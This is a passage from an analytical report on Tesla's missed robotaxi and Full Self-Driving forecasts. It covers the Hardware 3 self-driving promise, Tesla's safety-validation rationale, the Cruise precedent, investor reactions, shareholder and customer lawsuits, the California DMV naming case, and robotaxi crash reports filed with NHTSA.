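The two remaining forecasts in the table depend on customers' own cars. In April 2025 Musk was "confident" that owners in many American cities would be able to sleep in their Teslas by the end of that year. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars "next year", meaning 2027. Tesla's head of AI plans it for the second quarter, according to *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), from the Chinese technology site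 快科技. If Tesla meets that date, it will be 15 to 18 months late.

This also rules out the millions of autonomous Teslas that Musk predicted for the second half of 2026. Tesla's own fleet is far too small to supply them, so they would have to be customers' cars. 快科技 notes that V15, which Tesla began sending to customers on 21 November 2026, still requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

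According to Mathews, Musk also said in April 2025 that robotaxis would "move the financial needle" significantly by the second half of 2026. By April 2026, Musk had pushed the forecast back to 2027.

### The hardware promise

Musk based his largest forecasts on the idea that cars already on the road needed only better software. Tesla had told buyers in 2016 that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware", as quoted by Electrek (2026). This was a more serious promise than any of the forecasts because it described a product already on sale. Customers could rely on this statement when buying the FSD package, for which Tesla at one point charged as much as $15,000.

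The claim failed first for the cars it was originally about. Their second-generation Tesla computer proved inadequate, and the company replaced it with Hardware 3 (Electrek, 2025). Some owners had to argue for the upgrade. In one case, Tesla wanted a customer who wished to subscribe to FSD to pay $1,000 for it, but a judge ordered the company in 2022 to do the work for free (Electrek, 2025).

Tesla then made the same claim about Hardware 3, telling buyers from 2019 onwards that their cars had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving", according to Electrek (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Tesla installed the computer from early 2019 to early 2023, and Quartz (2026) puts the number of cars at about 4 million. Tesla's German factory kept installing it until the spring of 2024.

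Tesla took more than a year to abandon the claim. In January 2025 Musk admitted that Hardware 3 was not powerful enough for unsupervised driving and said that Tesla would offer replacements. In October 2025 the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, partly took this back, saying, "We've not completely given up on hardware 3." Electrek noticed that Tesla changed the wording about self-driving hardware in its letter to shareholders at about the same time. Musk settled the matter with his admission on the April 2026 call, adding that Tesla "did think at one point" that Hardware 3 would be capable enough.

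On the same call he offered customers who had bought FSD a discounted trade-in for a Hardware 4 car, or new parts for the car they had. He said service centres would replace computers and cameras too slowly, so Tesla would have to build "micro-factories" in major metropolitan areas. According to Alvarez, he expected that converting every Hardware 3 car would eventually make sense, because converted cars could join the Robotaxi fleet. Elluswamy promised that, in the meantime, the older computer would get a distilled version of V14 by the end of June. A distilled version is a smaller network trained to imitate the larger one, which suits a less powerful computer.

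Tesla has not set up the micro-factories. As of July 2026, AI5, the chip Tesla might use to upgrade the older cars, was not yet in production, and Musk said it would go first into Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Lambert reported that on the October earnings call, Tesla skipped a question about Hardware 3 upgrades that was among the five most popular with shareholders.

### A fault in the chip

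At the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk gave a new explanation for Hardware 3's shortfall. He said Hardware 3 was supposed to have about a third of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth but in practice has only an eighth. He blamed a part of the chip's network controller that Tesla had licensed from another company, and likened the problem to a hardware defect, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had discovered the fault. Tesla had previously attributed the shortfall to self-driving needing more computing power than it had expected, according to IT之家.

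The published numbers fit his account. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that in 2019 Tesla announced a bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second for each Hardware 3 chip. It lists 224 for Hardware 4, 3.3 times as much. If the older chip had only an eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth, it would be working at 28 gigabytes per second, about 41% of its advertised speed.

Musk said in April that memory bandwidth is "the choke point" for an autoregressive transformer, a kind of network that produces its output in steps, each depending on the ones before. In the simplest case, the computer has to read the whole network from memory at every step. If the network takes up 2 gigabytes, Hardware 4 could manage 112 steps a second, Hardware 3 as designed 34, and Hardware 3 as built 14. Engineers can shrink the network to regain some speed, as Tesla did with V14, but a smaller network usually drives less well.

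A chip fault still cannot account for the whole broken promise, because it does not explain why Hardware 3 cars also need new cameras or why the promise had already failed for the 2016 cars, which had a different computer. There is also no evidence that Hardware 3 would have been good enough at its full speed, since owners with the much faster Hardware 4 still have to watch the road. Engineers who write software for a chip would normally measure its memory speed early, so Tesla may well have known about the fault while it was still selling these cars as ready for self-driving. The explanation does little to excuse the sales claims until Musk says when the company found the fault.

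The offer to owners has become narrower since April. Musk agreed at the meeting that people who had bought FSD for a Hardware 3 car could transfer it to a new Tesla and get a discount, but he gave no amount, starting date or conditions. WinFuture notes that he announced no replacement computers. It also cites a report that Tesla had cancelled AI4.5, the chip that had seemed the most likely replacement, because it too had memory bandwidth problems. Owners who want what Tesla advertised must therefore buy another car, and new Teslas cannot yet drive unsupervised either.

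WinFuture reports that an estimated 300,000 Hardware 3 owners, fewer than one in twelve, bought the FSD package. According to 快科技, some paid $8,000 to $15,000. If all 300,000 had paid prices in that range, Tesla would have collected $2.4 billion to $4.5 billion for a capability the cars will not have without new hardware.

Tesla now says Hardware 4 is sufficient for Unsupervised FSD. Electrek was sceptical in April 2026, noting that Tesla had revised the computer three times in about two years. The claim has better support than earlier ones because Model Ys of this hardware generation already carry passengers in Texas with nobody at the wheel. However, they operate inside zones Tesla has mapped and tested, while Tesla promised customers a car that could drive itself wherever they lived.

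## Tesla's explanation: expansion slowed for safety

When Musk set the dozen-state target in April 2026, he said that "the limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation," according to Alvarez. He added that the driverless cars had not injured anyone so far and that he wanted to keep it that way. In *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*, Wayt contrasted his caution with the wild optimism of Tesla's usual calls and noted how much time Musk spent on constraints.

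The basic case for expanding slowly is sound, because every additional car without a safety monitor exposes more people to the software's mistakes. A company should keep its fleet small until it knows how often its software would cause a serious crash.

Tesla's executives added to this explanation on the July earnings call. Musk said that 30,000 to 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that almost none of the deaths make the news. He said that if a Tesla robotaxi injured even one person, it would make headlines around the world and regulators would "immediately clamp down on our activities", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi’s slow rollout gets explanation from Elon Musk*. He hoped the cars would not even run over a pet. Taneja, the chief financial officer, said Tesla wanted to fix problems "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before deploying many more cars, CTV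 News reported.

Colin Langan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked why Tesla still had dozens of cars on the road rather than hundreds. Elluswamy, the head of AI software, answered that robotaxis drive for most of the day, so even a few can cover many miles. He called the growth in mileage "literally exponential" and said outsiders found it hard to grasp because it was still at an early stage.

Tesla's later figures support him on the growth rate. In July, the company had reported 380,000 driverless miles. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) put the total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles, by the end of September. That is a fivefold increase in about ten weeks, or roughly 18% a week if the July figure was up to date. Even at 10% a week, mileage would grow about 140-fold in a year. But fast growth is much easier from a tiny base, and Waymo had driven more than 220 million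 autonomous miles by the end of March.

### How Tesla decides that a city is safe enough

Elluswamy outlined the validation process in April, after an analyst asked which safety measures gave Tesla the confidence to expand. Tesla runs a large fleet of test cars across the United States, which he called its QA (quality assurance) fleet. When a person in one of these cars takes over from the software, Tesla works out what would have happened if the person hadn't, partly in practice and partly in simulators built from neural networks. Tesla uses all these analyses to decide whether to expand.

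When a tester brakes because the car seems to be approaching a cyclist too fast, engineers can simulate what the software would have done from that moment. If the simulated car slows down half a second later and passes safely, the tester didn't need to brake. If it hits the cyclist, the tester prevented a crash, and Tesla has found a fault that would be dangerous in a car with no tester. This is more informative than counting interventions, since people also take over because they dislike the route or are in a hurry.

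Tesla combines these tests with data from customers' cars, which meet far more rare situations than test drivers can. One shareholder asked in April why Tesla did not put thousands of robotaxis with safety monitors on the road if validation was the bottleneck. Those robotaxis would add little to the mileage Tesla already gets from customers. A thousand of them driving 100 miles a day would add 37 million miles a year, less than half a percent of the nearly 10 billion that customers had already driven on FSD. They would also teach Tesla little about operating without anyone on board, such as what happens when a car gets stuck and nobody can move it, and a small driverless fleet is the right place to learn that.

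The Cybercab needs some separate validation because its chassis is new. Musk said in July that Tesla was collecting data with Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals, and would put more of them in cities once it was confident in the results.

The simulator is the weak point of the process. It has to predict how the cyclist and every other road user would have reacted, and it is likely to be least reliable in the unusual situations that matter most, because it has few examples of them to learn from. Interventions also reveal only the dangers that a person noticed, so there would be no intervention to study if both the software and the tester missed a hazard and nothing happened.

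Tesla cannot yet make up for this with driverless experience. In July, Elluswamy reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He may not have counted the crashes Tesla reported to NHTSA as "notable". Even a record with no incidents would prove little over that distance. It would give 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about three incidents per 380,000 miles, or one every 127,000 miles.

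In July Musk set a far higher goal, saying that the service would ideally be 99.999999% reliable. He did not specify a unit, but if he meant miles, that is one failure per 100 million miles. To demonstrate this from driverless miles alone, Tesla would need to drive about 300 million without a failure, or 150 times what it had driven by the end of September. Tesla therefore has to rely heavily on simulation and customer data, neither of which outsiders can see. When the analyst asked in April about Tesla's miles per intervention, accident and fatality, Elluswamy said Tesla tracked all of them but gave no figures.

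### Waiting for V15

In April, Musk also cited planned safety improvements as a reason to hold back. He called V14.3 "the last piece of the puzzle" for Unsupervised FSD, but said planned changes to the software's architecture would improve safety significantly. He said he thought it "wouldn't be right" to deploy at very large scale before making them.

Waiting for V15 before expanding could also save work. V15 is a rewrite, so Tesla would have to repeat at least some of its testing. If it validated V14 in dozens of cities shortly before replacing it, much of that work would be wasted.

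An example shows what Tesla might gain by waiting. Expected injuries equal miles driven multiplied by injuries per mile. Suppose V14 is involved in one injury per million miles and V15 in one per 5 million, and V15 will be ready in six months. Suppose also that a large service drives 10 million miles a month and a small one drives 100,000. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of Tesla's performance.

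| Choice | Injuries in first six months, on V14 | Injuries in next six months, on V15 | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up now | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Stay small, then scale up | 0.6 | 12 | 12.6 |

By waiting, Tesla would avoid about 59 injuries in robotaxi crashes. Musk's argument is most persuasive in this case because a short delay would spare many people.

However, the benefit of waiting depends on how dangerous V14 is compared with the driving it would replace, not on how good V15 is. Tesla says a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images, makes the critical intervention rate 25 times better (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). If injuries fell by the same factor, the second column would show 2.4 in both rows, and the gap between the totals would still be 59. Tesla can update a fleet of any size as soon as V15 is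 ready, so waiting only avoids six months of large-scale driving on V14.

Waiting for a known improvement can also go on indefinitely, because a software company nearly always has another one planned. Elluswamy said in July that the robotaxis were already running early builds of V15 with about 40% of the planned improvements. V15 has since reached customers, who still have to supervise it. Unless Tesla states the injury rate at which V15 would be good enough, it could use the same argument to wait for V16.

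### If V14 is already safer than a human

On the same April call, Musk said that even V14 was "significantly safer than a human". If he is right, the delay will lead to more deaths, because most people who can't get a robotaxi will still travel, many of them in cars driven by people.

In the example, Tesla would withhold 59.4 million robotaxi miles by staying small for six months. Suppose human drivers drove all those miles instead, with two injuries per million miles, twice V14's assumed rate. The delay would prevent about 59 injuries in Tesla's own cars but allow about 119 in other people's, a net increase of about 59. In general, delay adds injuries equal to the miles withheld multiplied by the difference between the human rate and V14's rate.

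Musk's figures for road deaths make the objection more serious. If cars half as deadly as human drivers did a tenth of American driving, they would save 1,500 to 2,000 lives a year. Nobody could identify the people who would otherwise die, or would blame Tesla for their deaths, but they matter no less than someone hit by a robotaxi.

The comparison is less favourable to robotaxis once it includes miles driven without passengers. A robotaxi that drives three miles to replace two miles in a private car has to be at least one and a half times as safe per mile to be as safe overall. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, so the robotaxi would have to be safer still.

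Musk also gave no data for his claim about V14, and the available estimates don't show whether it is true. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate that a 25-fold improvement would bring V15 to roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the earlier software. Most of those interventions might not have prevented a crash, and the software's crash rate without supervision depends on the share that did. If that share was one in 100, the earlier software would crash every 200,000 miles, or about every 15 years for someone who drives 13,500 miles a year; if it was one in 1,000, it would crash about every 150 years. Tesla's simulations should give it an estimate of that share, so it could support Musk's claim by publishing the results.

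Tesla could be cautious because it is less sure of V14 than Musk sounded. But if Tesla believes V14 is much safer than a human driver, the risk of injuries alone doesn't justify the delay. Musk gave another reason in July, saying that regulators would react to a single injury by restricting the whole service.

### Cruise and the cost of one crash

The best precedent for that fear is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still struck her. The Cruise car then misclassified the collision as a side impact, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

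California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the state's utilities commission suspended the company's permission to carry passengers. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Cruise never reopened its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

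Cruise shows why a company might accept a delay even if more people die in the short term. If a company expands too early and one crash takes its safe service off the road for years, the service can't prevent injuries during that time. The sequence of events in Cruise's crash was also so unusual that the company could easily have driven millions more miles without encountering it, which is a good reason to test rare cases in simulation.

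But the crash alone did not close Cruise, which might well have survived if it had been candid from the first day. The Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had misrepresented safety information, and the dispute centred on whether Cruise had properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. When General Motors withdrew a month later, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

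Musk's claim that regulators would clamp down after any injury is too strong. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, but Waymo continued to operate.

How long Tesla should wait depends on how likely an injury is to stop the service. In the example, scaling up immediately leads to 60 injuries in six months. If each injury had a 1% chance of causing a shutdown, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 45%, and waiting would prevent more injuries overall if a shutdown lasted longer than about seven months. If the chance per injury were 0.1%, the chance of a shutdown would be only 6%, and it would have to last nearly five years to justify the wait. Tesla has published no estimate of this risk, so its regulatory argument is reasonable but impossible to check.

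V15 would reduce the danger but not remove it. At the example's improved rate, a service driving 10 million miles a month would be involved in about 24 injuries a year, some of them caused entirely by other drivers. Tesla can hope to have no injuries while it has dozens of cars, but at the scale Musk has promised, it will have to decide how many injuries it will accept and persuade regulators that the number is low enough.

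## Critics, investors and courts on the missed dates

Musk said in April 2026 that validation was limiting the robotaxi expansion, almost four months after he missed his deadline for reaching half the US population. Critics see another broken promise that he later explained as caution. Investors who support Tesla accept that his dates slip but think the company is heading towards an enormous business. More sceptical analysts largely ignore both accounts and count what Tesla has delivered.

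### Broken promises or late ones

Journalists have mostly made the critics' case by comparing Musk's statements with the actual service. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026) opened with his July 2025 forecast and the "glowing early reviews" from riders Tesla had picked, then described the service almost a year later. CleanTechnica had made a similar comparison in January, more sarcastically. Fred Lambert of Electrek has also pursued questions Tesla avoids, such as what it will do for owners of Hardware 3 cars.

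When Tesla's Austin service opened in June 2025, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Reuters that a successful trial would be only "the end of the beginning" and that a full robotaxi industry could take years or decades to develop. If an outside engineer could see then that most of the work lay ahead, Tesla could have too.

Musk promised to be "very cautious" on the same July 2025 call where he gave the half-the-population goal, so the critics go too far if they mean that he invented the caution afterwards. Safety justifies the slow rollout, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because Tesla knew it would have to validate its software and a realistic date would have allowed time for that. In October 2025 Musk suggested about three months with a safety driver in each new metropolitan area. If he had allowed for that in July,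 Tesla would have had a little over two months to open in enough places to cover half the country, assuming he meant rides with no employee on board.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush and one of Tesla's best-known supporters on Wall Street, predicted in December 2025 that Robotaxi would launch in more than 30 cities during 2026. He has an interest in the outcome, because an investment fund that carries his name owns Tesla shares. Funds run by Cathie Wood's ARK Invest have also long held a large position in the company. In June 2024 ARK estimated that a Tesla share would be worth $2,600 in 2029, more than ten times its price at the time, and attributed nearly 90% of Tesla's projected value to robotaxis.

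These investors have a stake in Tesla, but there is a sound argument for caring more about direction than dates. Suppose an investor discounts future profits at 10% a year and thinks Tesla has a 50% chance of building a large robotaxi business. If the business arrives three years late, its value today falls by about a quarter. But if seeing driverless Teslas carry passengers raises the investor's estimate of success from 50% to 70%, its value rises by 40%. Together, the two changes raise the value by about 5%.

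The argument is weak because it treats the delay and the chance of success as separate. A long run of missed dates is evidence that the problem is harder than Tesla thought, and each year of delay gives competitors time to win customers. An investor who forgives every missed date also needs another way to tell if the direction was wrong. Growth in driverless miles would be one test, and a published injury rate would be a better one.

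After the July 2026 call, Barclays' analysts wrote that Tesla "hasn't met previously laid out targets" and had given no new targets for expansion, according to CTV News. They wanted more evidence that its capabilities were "inflecting", meaning that progress was about to accelerate. Colin Langan raised the same concern when he asked why Tesla had only dozens of cars, as did Paul Miller when he compared its mileage with Waymo's.

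Tesla's January plan was to open in seven new metropolitan areas by the end of June. Two days before the July call, it had opened in only three of them, which supports Barclays's view. It announced Tampa and Orlando the day before the call, after several analysts had written about the slow expansion.

This approach avoids guessing about Musk's sincerity or Tesla's profits in the 2030s, but it can recognise a sudden acceleration only after it has happened. If driverless mileage is growing exponentially, as Elluswamy claimed in July, counting cities would make Tesla look slow until shortly before its robotaxi service became large. Still, it is fair for analysts to use the cities and dates, because Tesla chose them itself.

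### What rides on the dates

Tesla's share price depends heavily on investors' expectation that robotaxis and Optimus robots, which barely exist as businesses yet, will become its main sources of revenue. The shares traded at more than 166 times forward earnings in July 2026, CTV News reported, so investors were paying more than $166 for each dollar of profit they expected over the following year. Other carmakers and the largest technology companies trade at far lower multiples.

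Tesla's profits would have to rise to about five and a half times their current level for its price-to-earnings multiple to fall from 166 to 30 without a drop in the share price. At 25% growth a year, that would take nearly eight years, during which shareholders would gain nothing from the price. A buyer at 166 times earnings is already paying for a good deal of future success, so a delay can reduce the value of the shares even if that success eventually comes.

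Tesla's shares had lost nearly 17% that year before the July call. On the afternoon after the call, they were down another 13%, on course for their biggest one-day percentage fall in more than a year. That brought the year's loss to about 28%. CTV News judged that the robotaxi update had probably contributed to the 13% fall.

If four-fifths of the share price depended on robotaxis and robots, and investors again took 10% off that part for each year of waiting, a 13% fall would match a delay of a little under two years. Investors could also have lowered their estimate of the business's chance of success, or reacted to other parts of the results, so the calculation shows only that a fall of this size is a plausible response to a delay.

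The smaller fall after the April call is much weaker evidence about robotaxis. Tesla said on the call that it would spend more than $25 billion in 2026 on equipment, factories and other long-term investments, up from a forecast of about $20 billion and roughly three times its spending the year before. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Boosts Spending Plan to $25 Billion for AI, Robot Push* (2026), the shares rose in after-hours trading, lost those gains after Musk and his colleagues discussed the spending, and were down 3.2% shortly after 10 the next morning. Musk also set the dozen-state target on the call, but the timing suggests the spending was the main cause.

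Musk's pay depends partly on robotaxis and self-driving software. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a plan that could give him about 424 million shares over ten years, in twelve equal parts. To earn each part, he has to raise the company's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet an operating milestone. One milestone is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, and another is 10 million active FSD subscriptions. The rest concern car deliveries, humanoid robots and profits.

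Tesla is far from both self-driving milestones. Its Robotaxi fleet in January 2026 was a tiny fraction of the required million cars, and in April it had about an eighth of the active FSD customers Musk needs. But the subscription milestone is easier to reach than it sounds, because the plan's loose definition of FSD appears to include software that needs a human supervisor.

The plan sets no deadlines during its ten-year term, so Musk loses nothing under it by missing a year-end target. An optimistic forecast could help him by raising Tesla's market value, but the company averages that value over several months, and he would still have to meet the operating milestone. The plan therefore gives him a strong reason to build the service and a much weaker one to exaggerate how soon it will arrive.

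### When a missed forecast becomes fraud

Under US securities law, shareholders who sue for fraud over a missed forecast must show that the statement was false or misleading when the company made it. They must also show scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless about the truth.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1995 to discourage weak lawsuits, includes a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements such as plans and predictions. Shareholders cannot win damages over such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. If the warnings were inadequate, shareholders still have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. A company can protect a spoken forecast by referring listeners to a written list of risks, as Tesla does at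 the start of its earnings calls.

The safe harbor does not cover false statements about the present, but these can be hard to separate from forecasts. Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities Class Action* describes a 2021 ruling in a suit over delays in producing Tesla's Model 3. Tesla had said it was "on track" to meet a production goal, which shareholders called a false claim about its current progress. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of the suit. It reasoned that anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable, so the phrase added nothing concrete to the forecast. The safe harbor would not have protected Tesla if it had falsely said that a particular production line was already running.

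### The shareholder suits

Shareholders sued over Musk's self-driving forecasts and lost. Their suit, led by two benefit funds for public employees in Oakland County, Michigan, covered statements from 2019 to 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed it in September 2024, finding that some of the statements were not necessarily false, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

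The appeal judges considered eight statements about timelines and found that at least four were clearly opinions. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an opinion that turns out to be wrong can still be lawful. Shareholders have to show that the speaker didn't believe it, that it contained a false fact, or that it was misleading because the speaker left out something about its basis. The funds had not adequately alleged that Musk doubted his own dates.

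The investors relied partly on letters Tesla had sent to California regulators in late 2020 and March 2021, which were more guarded than Musk's public remarks. The judges said the letters could not prove that his earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had told the regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his timeline was impossible. Such extrapolation could plausibly explain how a sincere person kept missing his own deadlines.

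Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology was highly complex and might not proceed as planned, and the judges said this weakened any suggestion of intent to deceive. The funds argued that Musk was closely involved in the engineering, but they did not identify anything he had learned there that contradicted his statements. His large share sales did not persuade the judges either, since he sold after the bad news was public and could have been raising money to pay for Twitter.

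The judges did not need to decide whether the safe harbor protected Musk's forecasts, because the suit failed on other grounds. They also left open whether Tesla had temporarily lost that protection through a 2018 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Tesla would have lost it for only three years, so the settlement could not affect the forecasts Musk made in 2025 and 2026.

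Tesla won, but the judges did not find that the forecasts were reasonable. They assessed the complaint before either side had presented evidence. The 1995 act generally prevents shareholders from demanding a company's internal documents until their complaint survives this stage, yet those documents may be the only proof of what an executive knew. *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026), from the legal publisher Mealey's, reports that in January 2026 the court denied the funds' request to reconsider.

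Government investigators can obtain such documents more easily. After the 2024 dismissal, Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* noted that federal prosecutors and the SEC were investigating whether Tesla had misled the public about Autopilot.

A second shareholder suit began in Texas in August 2025, when Denise Morand sued Tesla, Musk, Taneja and the former finance chief Zachary Kirkhorn on behalf of people who bought shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025. She alleged that they had hidden "significant risk" in the self-driving technology, according to CFO Dive (2025). A few days before the suit, a Florida jury had awarded $329 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and held Tesla responsible for about $243 million of it. That case was about Autopilot's safety rather than its timetable, but Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* lists the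 verdict among the setbacks behind Morand's suit.

Tesla argues that it has already beaten "nearly identical allegations" in California and at the Ninth Circuit, according to *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026). The company asked the Texas court to dismiss the case on 22 April 2026, the day Musk set the dozen-state target, and Law360 lists no ruling on the request. The California decision doesn't bind a Texas court, but the same federal statute governs both cases, so Morand will need better evidence of what Tesla's executives knew.

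Neither suit, as filed, covers Musk's goal of reaching half the population. The first suit's period ends in 2023, and Morand's ends on the day the Austin service opened, a month before Musk announced the goal. Shareholders suing over that goal would need something like an internal schedule showing that Tesla expected to keep its monitors into 2026, and proof that Musk had seen it. They would have an even weaker case over his April 2026 target, because he said "I don't know" before giving the number of states. His older statements were legally riskier, particularly his 2019 statement that he was certain the software would be feature complete that year.

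### The customers' case

Tesla's customers have a different complaint because they paid for a product. Thomas LoSavio spent $8,000 on two self-driving packages for a new Model S in early 2017. He says he was persuaded by claims that the car already had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed all the warranty claims in his case but allowed him to argue that Tesla had misled him. Under the California consumer laws he relies on, the main question is whether a statement would mislead a reasonable buyer.

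In August 2025, Lin let LoSavio represent other California customers who had paid for FSD between October 2016 and July 2024 (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). For most of that period, the group included only customers who had opted out of Tesla's arbitration agreement, under which buyers settle disputes privately instead of in court.

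To sue together, the customers had to show that nearly all of them had seen the same misleading claim. Lin accepted this for the hardware claim, which had appeared on Tesla's Autopilot web page from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla runs no conventional advertising and sells its cars directly, so she thought almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read the company's description of it.

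She rejected the same argument for the cross-country drive, even though Tesla did not dispute that it had failed to provide that capability. Musk had made the prediction at a press conference and in a few Twitter posts, one of which, from 2017, drew about 300 responses. This made the prediction too obscure, in legal terms, to support a joint claim, although journalists have cited the missed date for years.

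Lin also noted evidence that Tesla had never applied for California's approval to deploy a car at Level 3 or above. Tesla had mentioned regulatory approval in its marketing as one of the things customers were waiting for. On replacing customers' computers, Musk said he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

Tesla denies misleading anyone. On appeal, it argued that the customers had not shown they had all seen the hardware claim, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. On 16 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed and threw out Lin's order. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, had supported Tesla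 in the appeal.

The judges did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and LoSavio's case continues. But thousands of customers have lost the right to sue together for now, and few people can afford a long lawsuit over $8,000. Their lawyers told Claims Journal that the judges had not fully appreciated the claim's importance to Tesla's marketing. The customers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard and let them proceed together, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

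Lin's view of how people buy a Tesla was more realistic. A customer might skip one web page, but probably few people paid thousands of dollars for "Full Self-Driving" without coming across the company's message that their car would one day drive itself. The appeal judges applied a stricter test, which required proof that buyers had seen one particular statement.

### California's case over the names

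California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) won its case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," which it objected to because the software needs a driver's constant attention. The DMV licenses carmakers and dealers, so it could act against misleading marketing directly, without assembling a group of customers.

Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek (2026), which called the defence brazen. The DMV's knowledge could not stop a customer from misunderstanding the names. Still, Tesla had some reason to feel badly treated, since a company might reasonably take years of official silence as permission.

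An administrative law judge sided with the DMV after a five-day hearing. The judge said the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted by Electrek, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but gave Tesla a chance to correct its marketing before any penalty took effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

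By 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. It had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Tesla therefore avoided the suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). In October 2026 Claims Journal reported that Tesla had also dropped its "self-driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators there.

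## What the crash record shows

By the time of its April 2026 call, Tesla had reported 17 robotaxi crashes that took place before the end of March, and people were hurt in two of them. A safety monitor was in the car in all 17. On the call, Musk said Tesla had not had a single accident or injury in expanding Robotaxi. Elluswamy said there had been "zero incidents" and that Tesla's filings with NHTSA showed the same, according to Alvarez. Both were wrong about the service as a whole, though they appear to have been right about the driverless rides.

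### What Tesla has to report

Since 2021, an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes if automated driving was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies must report serious crashes within five days and minor ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, usually a month or two after the crashes.

Companies file driver-assistance crashes separately from automated-driving crashes. For years Tesla filed only driver-assistance reports, because Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, as Electrek explained. Tesla files crashes involving its Austin robotaxis under automated driving, even when a monitor is aboard.

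Tesla has to report a crash regardless of fault, whether a robotaxi runs into a pole or another driver hits a parked robotaxi. The number of reports is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, but it is a good test of a claim of "zero incidents", particularly when the person making the claim cites the same filings.

### Crashes with a monitor aboard

Electrek listed nine crashes that Tesla reported in Austin between July and November 2025. Robotaxis collided with two SUVs, a cyclist and an animal, and hit fixed objects twice. Most of the known speeds were low, and the highest was 27 mph, when a robotaxi hit the animal. Five more crashes in December and January brought the total to 14, the number in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In the fifteenth crash, a robotaxi hit a fixed object at 9 mph. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, published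 by the Tesla accessories shop Basenor, puts the total at 17 by the end of March 2026.

Both injury crashes took place in July 2025, the service's first full month. Tesla originally reported that one had only damaged property. In December it amended the report to say that the crash had caused minor injuries and sent someone to hospital, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla made this correction four months before Musk said nobody had been hurt.

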